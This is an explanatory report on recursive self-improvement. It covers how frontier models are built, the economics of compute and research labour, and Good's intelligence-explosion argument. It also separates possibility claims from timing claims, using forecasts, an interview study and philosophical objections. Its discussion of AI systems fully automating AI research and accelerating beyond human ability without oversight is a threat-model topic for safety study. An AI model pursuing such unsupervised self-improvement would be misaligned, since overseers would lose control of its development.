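# Whether AI Systems Could Build Better AI Systems, and How Soon

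## How AI systems are built, and the idea that they could build their successors

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which can then help more with the next ones. The idea dates from the 1960s. It became a practical question in the 2020s, when AI companies began using their own models to write code and run experiments for new models. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems could do all the work of building their successors, whether progress would then keep speeding up, and how soon either might happen.

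### From architecture to finished model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The frontier models discussed here are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters, that are set through training on data rather than by a programmer. Companies keep many details secret, but they build their models in much the same broad stages.

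Researchers first choose an architecture, which sets how many layers the network has and how information passes between them. They also choose a training method, including the rule for adjusting the parameters and the size of each adjustment. Such settings are called hyperparameters. Meanwhile, other staff prepare the data by gathering text, code and images, removing duplicates and junk, deciding how much of each kind to use, and adding synthetic data generated by existing models.

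The next stage is pretraining, in which a program feeds the network a stretch of text and has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The program compares the prediction with the actual next token, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, a test or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, the developers evaluate the model on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), check it for dangerous abilities, and decide what to change next time.

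Most of the work of building an AI system is searching for changes that improve it. Researchers can rarely predict from theory which change to the data or the architecture will help, so they try many changes on small models, keep the ones that work, and check that the gains hold at larger sizes before they commit to the large, expensive training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, notes that people often call these preparatory experiments "derisking runs". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the daily work as painstaking and iterative, with researchers adjusting hyperparameters, running thousands of tests, and comparing outputs.

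*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research spending on compute went to the final training runs of released models. (Compute is the processing power used to train AI systems, run them and carry out experiments.) For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, which had disclosed their spending when they went public, it was 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but all three estimates are well below half.

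From here on, "AI research" means all of this work: ideas, code, experiments, training runs, data and evaluation. An AI system that could only supervise a final training run would be doing a small part of it. To replace the researchers, it would also have to choose the experiments and interpret the results.

### Labour, compute and data

AI research has three main inputs: research labour, compute and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides compute by use into training the model, running experiments, and running the AI systems that assist the researchers. These uses compete for the same chips, so a company that devotes more of them to running AI assistants has fewer left for the experiments their work requires.

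All the inputs have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's committed spending on compute for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute companies devote to running AI systems as research workers, though this would be among the most direct measures of how much AI labour already goes into AI research.

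The process produces two kinds of progress, in hardware and in software. Hardware progress means faster or cheaper chips, which add to the compute that companies gain by buying more chips. Software progress means getting more out of the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues measure it as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency triples, a company can train last year's model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to train a better model. By one simple measure, better algorithms alone cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year.

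Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates that range more widely, from 1.5 times a year for pretraining at small scale to 10 times a year for the whole training process. Estimating is hard partly because outsiders do not know how much compute went into most models released since 2024, so they cannot cleanly separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

The distinction is important for self-improvement because software gains can come back as labour almost at once. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the relation that recent economic models use:

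L = C × A

Here L is the amount of AI labour, C the compute available to run it, and A its computational efficiency. Suppose a company can run 10,000 copies of a model that does a researcher's job. If those copies find a way to run the model on half the compute, the company can run 20,000 copies on the chips it already has. A better chip design adds no labour until the new chips have been manufactured and installed in a data centre.

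But the two kinds of progress are partly linked. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which takes chips, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that algorithmic progress has historically depended on ever more compute. In one of the estimates they cite, pretraining efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale and 1.5 a year at small scale. If that is right, some software gains appear only for those who already have a lot of hardware.

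### Good's argument

The classic argument that machines could take over this work comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument has four steps.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines".
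4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, and so on, until machine intelligence had left human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

The third step is stronger than it may look, and someone who grants that the machine exists and that there is still room to improve it has little left to object to. If people designed the first machine that is far better than they are at design, that machine should be able to improve on their work, including itself. Its superior ability would not be enough to show this without the fact that people designed it.

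Ord points out that the fourth step, repetition, is only implicit in what Good wrote, and that each round has to add enough design ability to make the next one possible. The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument at length in *The Singularity*. According to Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Chalmers's version assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design further AIs. Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

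None of the four steps includes a date. The argument starts with a machine that already surpasses people at everything, and it holds whether engineers build that machine in 1980, in 2400 or never. It also does not depend on how they build it. Good believed that the designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning, but the argument does not rely on that theory. He also made a forecast, but it is separate from the four steps, and they do not support it.

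Read strictly, the argument also doesn't cover machines that are worse than people at even one thing. Yampolskiy mentions critics who see a catch-22 here, because self-improvement would need a superhuman machine to get started. Current versions of the idea avoid this problem by starting with less capable machines.

### Improvement without a program that rewrites itself

AI models could help build better successors without any program rewriting its own source code, which is how people often imagine it happening. A company could run several thousand AI agents, meaning models that can operate a computer and carry a task through many steps. Some agents would propose changes to the training code, and automated tests would reject the changes that break something. A data centre would train small models with the remaining changes, other agents would analyse the results, and people would decide which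 changes go into the next large training run. When the new model was ready, the company would use it in place of the old one, including to help develop the next model.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued early on that automating the separate tasks of AI research was a more direct route to better AI than building a single agent that transforms itself. These tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips, are loosely coupled, and none requires universal competence. Drexler argued that combining them in one agent makes the engineering harder, because drawing a boundary around a system does not simplify what is inside. It also gives up the advantage of a central developer, who can pool data from many copies of a system, train an upgrade and test it before release. Drexler pictured specialised services,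 whereas companies in 2026 rely more on general-purpose models, but they organise the work much as he described.

An example from Yampolskiy shows why a lone program rewriting itself is a poor model of AI research. A program that optimises other programs for speed might make itself 20% faster the first time it runs on its own code and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. Its method is fixed, and it gets no new information between rounds. A company's research loop takes in new experimental results and data, and more chips, in each round. The optimiser's quick stall is therefore not evidence that the company's research must stall, though that research may well hit limits of its own.

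The modern argument is that AI systems could help build their successors through a process that also depends on people, chips and tests. Showing that no AI model can usefully edit its own parameters would not refute this argument, because the process doesn't require a model to do that. However, a shortage of people, chips or tests can slow the process down.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

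Authors use the term for very different things. Ord deliberately uses it broadly, to cover both systems that improve their own files and systems that build an entirely new one. It applies whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains grow explosively or soon taper off.

Cunningham and colleagues compare definitions of the term and find them inconsistent. The loosest covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. A much narrower definition, which they attribute to Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, requires the technology to have fully automated its own improvement. Others require acceleration or feedback, whether or not people remain involved. Because of this inconsistency, the researchers largely set the term aside and directly define the conditions they care about.

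Technical papers use "self-improvement" in several more senses. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which maps 1,250 papers, notes that researchers use the term even when a model only revises its own draft answer. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires that the system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and use them afterwards. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes further, requiring that the mechanism that makes the improvements also be revised and that the revised mechanism guide later rounds. Yampolskiy's phrase "gets better at getting better" describes much the same requirement.

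Whether recursive self-improvement has begun can depend on how the term is defined. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, a news report of November 2026, reserves the term for AI that builds more powerful versions of itself without human intervention. It also cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Recursive self-improvement had therefore not begun under that definition, though it had been under way for years under Ord's.

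From here on, this report uses the term in Ord's wide sense. That sense is too loose to rely on much in an argument, so the report mostly argues with four narrower terms.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Assisted research | People direct AI research and AI systems do part of the work. |
| Full automation | AI systems can do all of AI research without human researchers. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Each AI generation speeds up the next enough that progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in outside inputs, such as staff and chips. |
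| Intelligence explosion | Self-sustaining acceleration that carries AI far beyond human ability. |

Two of these definitions differ slightly from those of Cunningham and colleagues, who define self-sustaining acceleration with outside inputs held constant and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects that outcome. Full automation concerns what AI systems *can* do, so a company might reach it and still employ human researchers because the law required it or because the organisation was slow to change.

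## Separating whether it can happen from when it will

A takeoff argument is an argument that AI will improve rapidly past human ability, usually because AI systems take over AI research. Every such argument combines a possibility claim, that AI systems can do something at all, with a timing claim about when they will do it. A timing claim is most useful as a probability for each date. The two claims need different support. Showing that machines can do every part of AI research doesn't establish when they will do it. Someone who extends a trend in benchmark scores to 2030 has assumed, without showing it, that nothing will stop the trend before then.

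### Sorting sentences by stage and question

A reader can check such an argument by sorting each sentence into one of six categories, according to which stage it is about (assisted research, full automation or self-sustaining acceleration) and whether it is about *if* or *when*. The reader can then check whether the evidence for each sentence belongs to the same category as the sentence. Many takeoff arguments fail this check because they use good evidence about assisted research to support a conclusion about acceleration.

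Some recent claims are fairly easy to classify. Semafor, in *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), wrote that AI has played a part in AI design for years, which is a claim about assisted research. A professor whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student in AI, but gave no date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, in an essay that the blogger akiranin discusses in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*.

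akiranin argues that even if Anthropic's Mythos model designed its own successor, a runaway climb to superintelligence would not necessarily follow, because the process might level off. The same essay cites a simple simulation by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and several economists. In it, full automation of software research, plus 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity (growth that speeds up without limit) within six years.

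| Stage | Can it happen? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted research | Yes, because it already does | Semafor: for years already |
| Full automation | A professor, to Field and colleagues: no obstacle in sight | Clark: at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | akiranin: not an automatic result of full automation | Davidson and co-authors: within six years, *if* software research is fully automatic |

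The professor's remark belongs in the middle row only if a PhD student's work is representative of all AI research. Clark's forecast is about a system that "could plausibly" build its successor, so it could come true even if no company lets a system do so.

Semafor also wrote that AI companies are close to automating their research cycle and creating positive feedback loops, which gives two stages a single date. These claims are better assessed separately, because companies could soon automate the cycle and the feedback could still be too weak to keep progress accelerating.

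### What "could" means

The word "could" has at least three meanings in these arguments, and people who agree on one often disagree on another.

AI systems could build better AI systems in the weakest sense of "could", which is that nothing in physics rules it out. People do AI research with their brains, which are physical systems, and it is hard to see what law of nature would prevent other physical systems from doing the same work. But this doesn't show that it will happen soon, or at all, since a city on Mars is also consistent with physics.

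A stronger claim is that present methods would get there with refinement and scale, without a conceptual breakthrough. Researchers do disagree about this. The professor who saw no obstacle pictured AI searching the huge space of design choices that affect a model, given enough compute and effort. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that current language models would not be able to produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas those are. akiranin describes a similar split over AI that matches people in every area. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is fairly hopeful about language models, while Yann LeCun, who has started his own company to try another approach, thinks they are a dead end.

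The remaining sense is that people could do it with the money, chips, energy and staff likely to be available. For example, in 1965 Good estimated that $100 billion might pay for simulating every neuron in a brain, at $10 per artificial neuron, but he doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes". This joke unit was a thousandth of the value of the economist J. M. Keynes to the world, which someone had estimated at £100 billion or more. A millikeynes was therefore £100 million, well under a hundredth of the estimated cost of the simulation.

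AI systems could build better AI systems soon only if there is both a method that works and the resources to carry it out. Good's brain simulation might have worked as a method, but the money for it was missing. A project could also have plenty of money and no method that works. Showing only that something is consistent with physics therefore gives almost no support to a claim about when it will happen.

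### Putting both claims into one distribution

The two claims fit together in one probability distribution. It has two parts: the chance *p* that the event ever happens, and a spread of dates given that it does. If *F* is the share of that spread before some date, then

chance that it happens before the date = p × F

A forecaster might give a 90% chance that full automation ever happens and put half of that before 2030. That means 45% on "before 2030", 45% on "2030 or later" and 10% on "never". If 2030 arrives without full automation, the first possibility is ruled out, and the other two, which add up to 55%, are rescaled to add up to 100%. The chance that full automation ever happens falls from 90% to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%.

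In general, the chance that the event ever happens, once the date has passed without it, is

p × (1 − F) / (1 − p × F)

A second forecaster also gives 90% to full automation ever happening, but puts only 5% of it before 2030. The same miss takes this forecaster from 90% to 89.5%. For the miss to do serious damage to the possibility claim, a forecaster has to have been very sure that full automation would come early if it came at all:

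| Share of the 90% placed before 2030 | Chance of full automation before 2030 | Chance that it ever happens, after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 45% | 82% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 99% | 89% | 8% |

The forecaster in the last row would have good reason to give up on full automation, but hardly anyone shares that forecaster's view. It requires believing that full automation is nearly certain within a few years but nearly impossible if it hasn't happened by then.

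A miss can even raise the probability assigned to the years that follow. Suppose the first forecaster had put half of the probability for later dates in the 2030s, which is 22.5% of the total. After the miss, the probability for the 2030s rises to 0.225/0.55, or about 41%. The forecaster can then say, without being evasive, "it didn't happen by 2030, but now I think it more likely than before that it will happen in the next ten years."

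If the 2030s also pass without full automation, the chance that it ever happens falls to about 69%. If half of that 69% was assigned to the 2040s, and they pass too, the chance falls to about 53%. A long run of missed dates is therefore evidence that full automation is impossible, although it takes decades to bring a confident forecaster down to even odds.

The formula uses only the fact that the date has passed. By 2030 the forecaster would also know how far AI systems had progressed. If they were doing nearly all of AI research but still failing at one part, the forecaster might be more confident in the possibility claim than when they made the forecast. If AI systems had stopped improving in 2027, that confidence should fall by more than the formula gives. A miss is also evidence about the method that produced the date. The forecaster in the 50% row has little to explain, because they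 always thought a miss was slightly more likely than not, but the forecaster in the 90% row should find out what went wrong before forecasting again.

### The dates that Good and Simon missed

Good (1962) is a useful test case because he dated his prediction and was candid that the date was a guess. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, "for what it is worth".

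In the same paper, Good allowed that machines might reach a ceiling. They would then be superb at retrieving information and could translate languages and write poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. His opinion about whether it could happen was therefore separate from his estimate of when, and he was more confident of it.

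Good's predicted dates then changed. In the 1965 paper, excerpted by organism.earth in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he referred to an earlier argument that such a machine would arrive within a few decades.

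The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. If Good had put the chance of such a machine ever being built at 90%, with two-thirds of that on dates before 2001, he would have given it a 60% chance of arriving within the century. These figures are invented, but they fit his phrase "more probable than not". The miss would then have lowered his probability of one ever being built from 90% to 75%, which is a real drop but doesn't refute the claim that such a machine is possible.

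Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, was much less cautious. In a 1957 speech, discussed in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), he and Allen Newell announced that machines could already think, learn and create. They expected that in "a visible future" machines would handle every kind of problem that people do.

Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* attributes it to *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), which puts the deadline at 1985, while AIWS's *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to *The New Science of Management Decision*.

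Simon's 1960 essay is better documented and has much the same deadline. Langlois (2002) quotes it with page numbers in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon predicted that it would be technically possible to substitute machines for every human function in organisations in "much less than twenty-five years", so well before 1985. He expected machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but thought that duplicating eyes, hands and legs would take longer.

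Simon put no probabilities on his forecasts, so the calculation can't be applied to them. They were also hard to score. According to Langlois, Simon maintained in 1994 that all his predictions had come true except one about chess. Langlois allows that whether they did depends on what counts as duplicating human thought, so a timing claim needs a test that both sides accept before the date arrives.

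Simon did distinguish, though, between what machines can do and what people will use them for. He considered a case where computers match executives in quality but are a hundred times faster at investment decisions and ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. He expected firms to give the investment decisions to computers and leave the grievances to executives, because the computers' advantage is smaller there. An AI company might keep some human researchers after full automation for the same reason.

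### How people confuse the two claims

According to Langlois, Simon held that computers could in principle perform essentially any human cognitive task and soon would. Moving from "in principle" to "soon" is the most common mistake in this area. It ignores the time needed to develop methods and obtain resources. A Semafor news item made a similar move, although it noted that people were still involved. It reported that AI has long helped with AI design and that new coding models can debug themselves, evidence that supports a claim about assisted research. It then quoted a researcher who thought that true self-improving systems were "right around the corner". The researcher may be right, but help with debugging is weak evidence for that prediction.

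The opposite mistake is to conclude that something is impossible because it is late. Good was sure that large computers would run at a billion pulses per second by about 1980. They didn't, but ordinary desktop processors passed that speed in 2000. Bostrom avoided this mistake in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*. He conceded that the history of AI is full of broken promises, but still argued that human-level AI might well appear within half a century.

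Old disappointments do seem to shape opinion. Academics told Field and colleagues that decades of unfulfilled promises had made their discipline sceptical. As the calculation shows, that record justifies some scepticism, but not the conclusion "never". A former researcher at a leading AI company had the opposite experience, saying that objections from earlier years "just turned out to be false". That gives some reason to doubt the remaining objections, but it doesn't show that they are false.

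Readers also treat conditional forecasts as unconditional ones. Davidson and his co-authors get a singularity in six years by assuming full automation of software research and some automation elsewhere, so they are not forecasting one six years from now. akiranin was somewhat alarmed by the number at first, but points out that full automation is not a given.

Forecasting a date requires including the probability that the condition is met. Suppose a reader accepts Clark's 60% chance of "no-human-involved" research by the end of 2028, and thinks it 50% likely that the simulation's other assumptions hold and its six-year estimate is right. That gives a 30% chance of a singularity by the end of 2034 by this route, plus some probability that automation comes later but growth is faster. The 30% is generous because it treats Clark's "no-human-involved" research and the economists' "fully automating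 software research" as the same event. Simply adding six years to 2028 would leave out these probabilities.

### What 25 researchers agreed on

The professor and the student were both interviewed for a study that is the best recent evidence on how AI researchers separate the two claims. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven of them through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal networks and referrals from earlier participants. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two were at nonprofits.

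Few participants denied that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, though the exact count depends on the question. Only two clearly dismissed the idea, but in a passage on how capable a system must be before it can improve itself, the researchers write that all but one acknowledged the possibility. They also found 23 participants comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as though it would follow naturally from automating AI research. Semafor reported this as 23 experts who said that automation could lead to an explosion, which is a stronger claim. Sixteen of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so many of the participants who were willing to discuss an explosion had reservations about one.

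The near-agreement is mostly that AI could build better AI in principle. Sceptics in the study argued that AI would need fundamental breakthroughs to keep improving without human oversight, but someone who believes this could still accept that it is possible, since those breakthroughs may come. Participants split, roughly by employer, over how to get there from present systems. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements. The academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles.

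The interviewers' broad definition of automation also made agreement easier. It included any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, which covers a good deal of research that people do with AI assistance.

The sample was not random, and it leaned towards people who had already thought about the subject. The interviewers searched for papers using phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", and six out of seven invitations led to no interview. They also looked for contrarians, which helps balance the sample, but the result of 23 out of 25 still can't be generalized to 92% of AI researchers. Participants said the split by employer was also biased, because believers tend to leave academia for the companies, and the companies need to impress investors.

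Field and colleagues report that participants disagreed widely about when an explosion would happen and how quickly, but give no range of dates and no counts. None of their 14 core questions asked for a date, though a few participants volunteered something close to one. A researcher at a frontier company assumed that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every four months, and guessed that it would take five more doublings to reach tasks that take a person 40 hours. That would take about 20 months, until around spring 2027. But this is a date for a level of skill, and we can't infer from it alone when AI could do all of AI research.

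The PhD student who doubted that current models could have paradigm-shifting ideas also expected that within a year or two AI would find ways to make pretraining significantly more efficient. These views are compatible because the first is about whether present methods can reach full automation, and the second is about when AI will contribute to research. If the interviewers had asked each participant how likely full automation is to ever happen and how likely it is to happen by 2030, readers could see how much of the disagreement was about dates.

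## Testing the argument that AI could do AI research

The argument that AI systems could do all of AI research has four premises, none of which depends on benchmark scores or forecasts.

1. AI systems are programs, and programs can write programs.
2. Human brains already do AI research, and brains are physical systems.
3. No known law of nature reserves that work for brains.
4. Researchers can check much of the work by running an experiment.

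The conclusion is that full automation of AI research is possible. The premises don't imply when it would happen or that progress would keep speeding up afterwards.

### Which premises carry the weight

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, partly because it is so weak. Compilers, which translate code written by people into instructions a chip can execute, have been writing programs in this sense since the 1950s. The argument depends on whether programs can write the programs that AI research needs, and for a long time the evidence looked poor. In *Self-improving AI*, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall (2007) called automatic programming one of the most poorly developed parts of the field and predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Nineteen years later, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026),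 Anthropic claimed that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. That is the company's own figure, but it is far from what Hall expected.

Chalmers supports the second premise by observing that every organ of the body seems to be a machine, a system of parts that obey laws, and that the brain is no exception. Serious opponents of the premise include Roger Penrose, who has argued that no computer could ever emulate human thought. But Penrose still treats the brain as a mechanical system, one that relies on quantum processes he thinks no algorithm can capture, so Chalmers replies that engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. If Penrose were right, though, the machine that does AI research might have to be something other than a program on ordinary chips, and the first premise would not help.

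The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still lack understanding or consciousness. This hardly matters for AI research, because whether a change to a training method improves the model doesn't depend on whether its author understood anything. The remaining objection is that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain. David Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't consider the matter settled.

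The argument depends mostly on the step from the third premise, that no law of nature forbids such a machine, to the conclusion that people can build one. The premise alone doesn't establish this, so Chalmers adds two arguments. The first is that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

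The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how easily it evolves will be living on one of those planets. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers accepted that this raised enough doubt to give the argument a secondary role, and he relied mainly on brain simulation. He allowed about a century to simulate individual cells well, another for the rest of the brain's structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings, but called these seat-of-the-pants estimates.

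The conclusion would hold without the fourth premise, because human brains do both the parts of research that experiments can check and the parts they can't. The premise matters for how hard automation would be. A system that has ten bad ideas for every good one can still make progress if a quick test removes the bad ones, but there is no such test for choosing which question is worth a month of compute. Salvaggio attributes many recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and argues that these gains don't imply progress on the rest of the work. Anyone who relies on the fourth premise to argue for an early date should therefore say how much of the research a test can score.

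### Chalmers's route beyond human level

Chalmers's 2010 paper gives the careful philosophical version of the argument, which goes beyond full automation to superintelligence. He divides the path into three steps, each of which someone could reject separately.

| Step | Claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. | Brain simulation and evolution |
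| Extension | If so, there will be AI more intelligent than any person. | Engineers can improve the method that produced the first system. |
| Amplification | If so, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. | More intelligence brings proportionally more ability to design intelligence. |

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two. All three estimates assume that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Full automation falls between the first two steps. It requires more than the abilities of an average person, who can't do AI research, but a system could replace a company's research staff without surpassing every human.

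Whether the extension step works depends on how people build human-level AI. Having children is the usual way of making human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observes that better sex doesn't lead to more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain has a similar limitation, because a more accurate simulation is only a more accurate copy of the same brain. So brain simulation, the method that best supports his first step, does little by itself to support the second. Machine learning is more promising, since engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

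The amplification step rests on the assumption that design ability grows in proportion to intelligence, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Suppose an AI system designs a successor that is 10% more capable, and every later generation also manages 10%. After *n* generations, capability relative to the first system is

1.1ⁿ

and it passes 100 at the 49th generation. Now suppose the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, capability never rises more than about 21% above the starting point. The first generation is the same in both cases. A company that had just watched its model design a 10% better successor would therefore not know which of the two series it was in.

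### Designing something more capable than the designer

Many people feel that nothing can design something more capable than itself. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that the fundamental open problem of the field was whether a system can intentionally invent a more capable one.

The intuition is generally wrong. In 2017, the machine-learning researcher François Chollet published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a response by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which uses AlphaGo Zero as one of its examples. This program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and in three days it was far better than any human player. Its designers couldn't have told it which moves to make, but they supplied a learning method and a way of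 scoring games, and it learned to choose moves through training.

But Go is a narrow skill, and some critics think general intelligence is different. Igor Aleksander argued that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete knowledge of our own psychology. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution could take a different route from the human one, without that knowledge. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a higher computational class. But if people are computers in this sense, a mouse and Einstein belong to the same class, so machines could improve a great deal without moving to a higher one.

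Even if nothing could build a system more capable than itself, AI research could still be fully automated. People already build AI systems, so a machine only as capable as they are could build them too. The limit would stop successive systems from improving beyond roughly human level, so it is an objection to self-sustaining acceleration.

### Matching a designer and improving without limit

Hall argues that if people can build a machine as intelligent as they are, that machine can build another at the same level, but it doesn't follow that the machine or its makers can build ever better ones. Hall calls the missing property "universality," a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit.

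Experience up to 2007 was discouraging. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to the open-ended learning that AI researchers wanted, but both stopped making progress. Sceptics came to call the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall adds that chimpanzees learn a good deal but would never create a chimp-level AI, however long they worked on it, and that humans might also have a limit, though a higher one.

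Hall nevertheless concludes that universality is possible. By the reasoning that explains AM's failure, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, but it didn't. He finds the example of science more convincing. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans and get stuck in their ways, but science as a whole keeps overturning its assumptions and shows no sign of reaching a limit. If people can build a machine that matches one scientist, they can build a community of such machines. However, a few centuries of science can't rule out a limit that we haven't reached yet.

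Hall inferred that any takeoff would be slower than people imagined, because it would have to wait for many research-level AIs. Getting enough of them is less of an obstacle now that a company can run thousands of copies of a model. But Hall valued the scientific community for its variety, which allows a maverick like Alfred Wegener to be right about continental drift when the rest of the field is wrong. Salvaggio points out that AI agents are currently many instances with the same training. Ten thousand of them may be more like one scientist with a lot of time than like a scientific community. Companies could train more varied models, so this is more a problem with the present approach than a reason to think AI couldn't do AI research.

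Hall's distinction is an argument against self-sustaining acceleration, but not against full automation or very fast progress. Hall calculated that if Moore's law continued, then ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times faster at the same cost and could take a college course in ten minutes. Such a machine could transform research even if it never had an idea that a person couldn't have.

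### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that our ability to solve problems comes mostly from our language, books, tools and institutions, so making one brain more intelligent would change little. He noted that people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, but argued that this AI would be no more able to create something more intelligent than itself than an individual person is.

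Part of his case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. MIRI replies that we don't face all possible problems. If a coin has landed heads a million times, heads is the better bet for the next toss, at least in our universe. A method that exploits such regularities can be very general in practice. Chalmers shows that the argument also works without the idea of general intelligence. It applies to any ability that helps a system create others with more of that ability, such as programming.

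Chollet's point about dependence on surroundings is stronger, but AI systems can have surroundings too. When Chris Nunn raised a similar worry about culture, Chalmers answered that engineers could provide it by placing the AI among other intelligent systems. For AI research, the surroundings are mainly papers, code, test results and a data centre, and companies already connect their models to these. Chollet expected future AIs to help civilisation make better ones. His objection is therefore to a machine that improves rapidly on its own, and it is compatible with full automation of AI research.

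Chollet's objection has more force against acceleration. He argued that science has long improved its own tools and still advances at a roughly linear pace, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. His example is that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as in the fifty years before. Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with some of Chollet's essay but holds that science has been accelerating precisely because it uses its own results. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, which then run simulations for physicists.

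In its reply, MIRI cites the exponential growth of world GDP, which is not a measure of scientific discovery. MIRI broadly concedes that recent scientific progress has been linear, and blames human bureaucracy without offering evidence. Chollet therefore still has a good historical reason to doubt that better tools always speed up a field.

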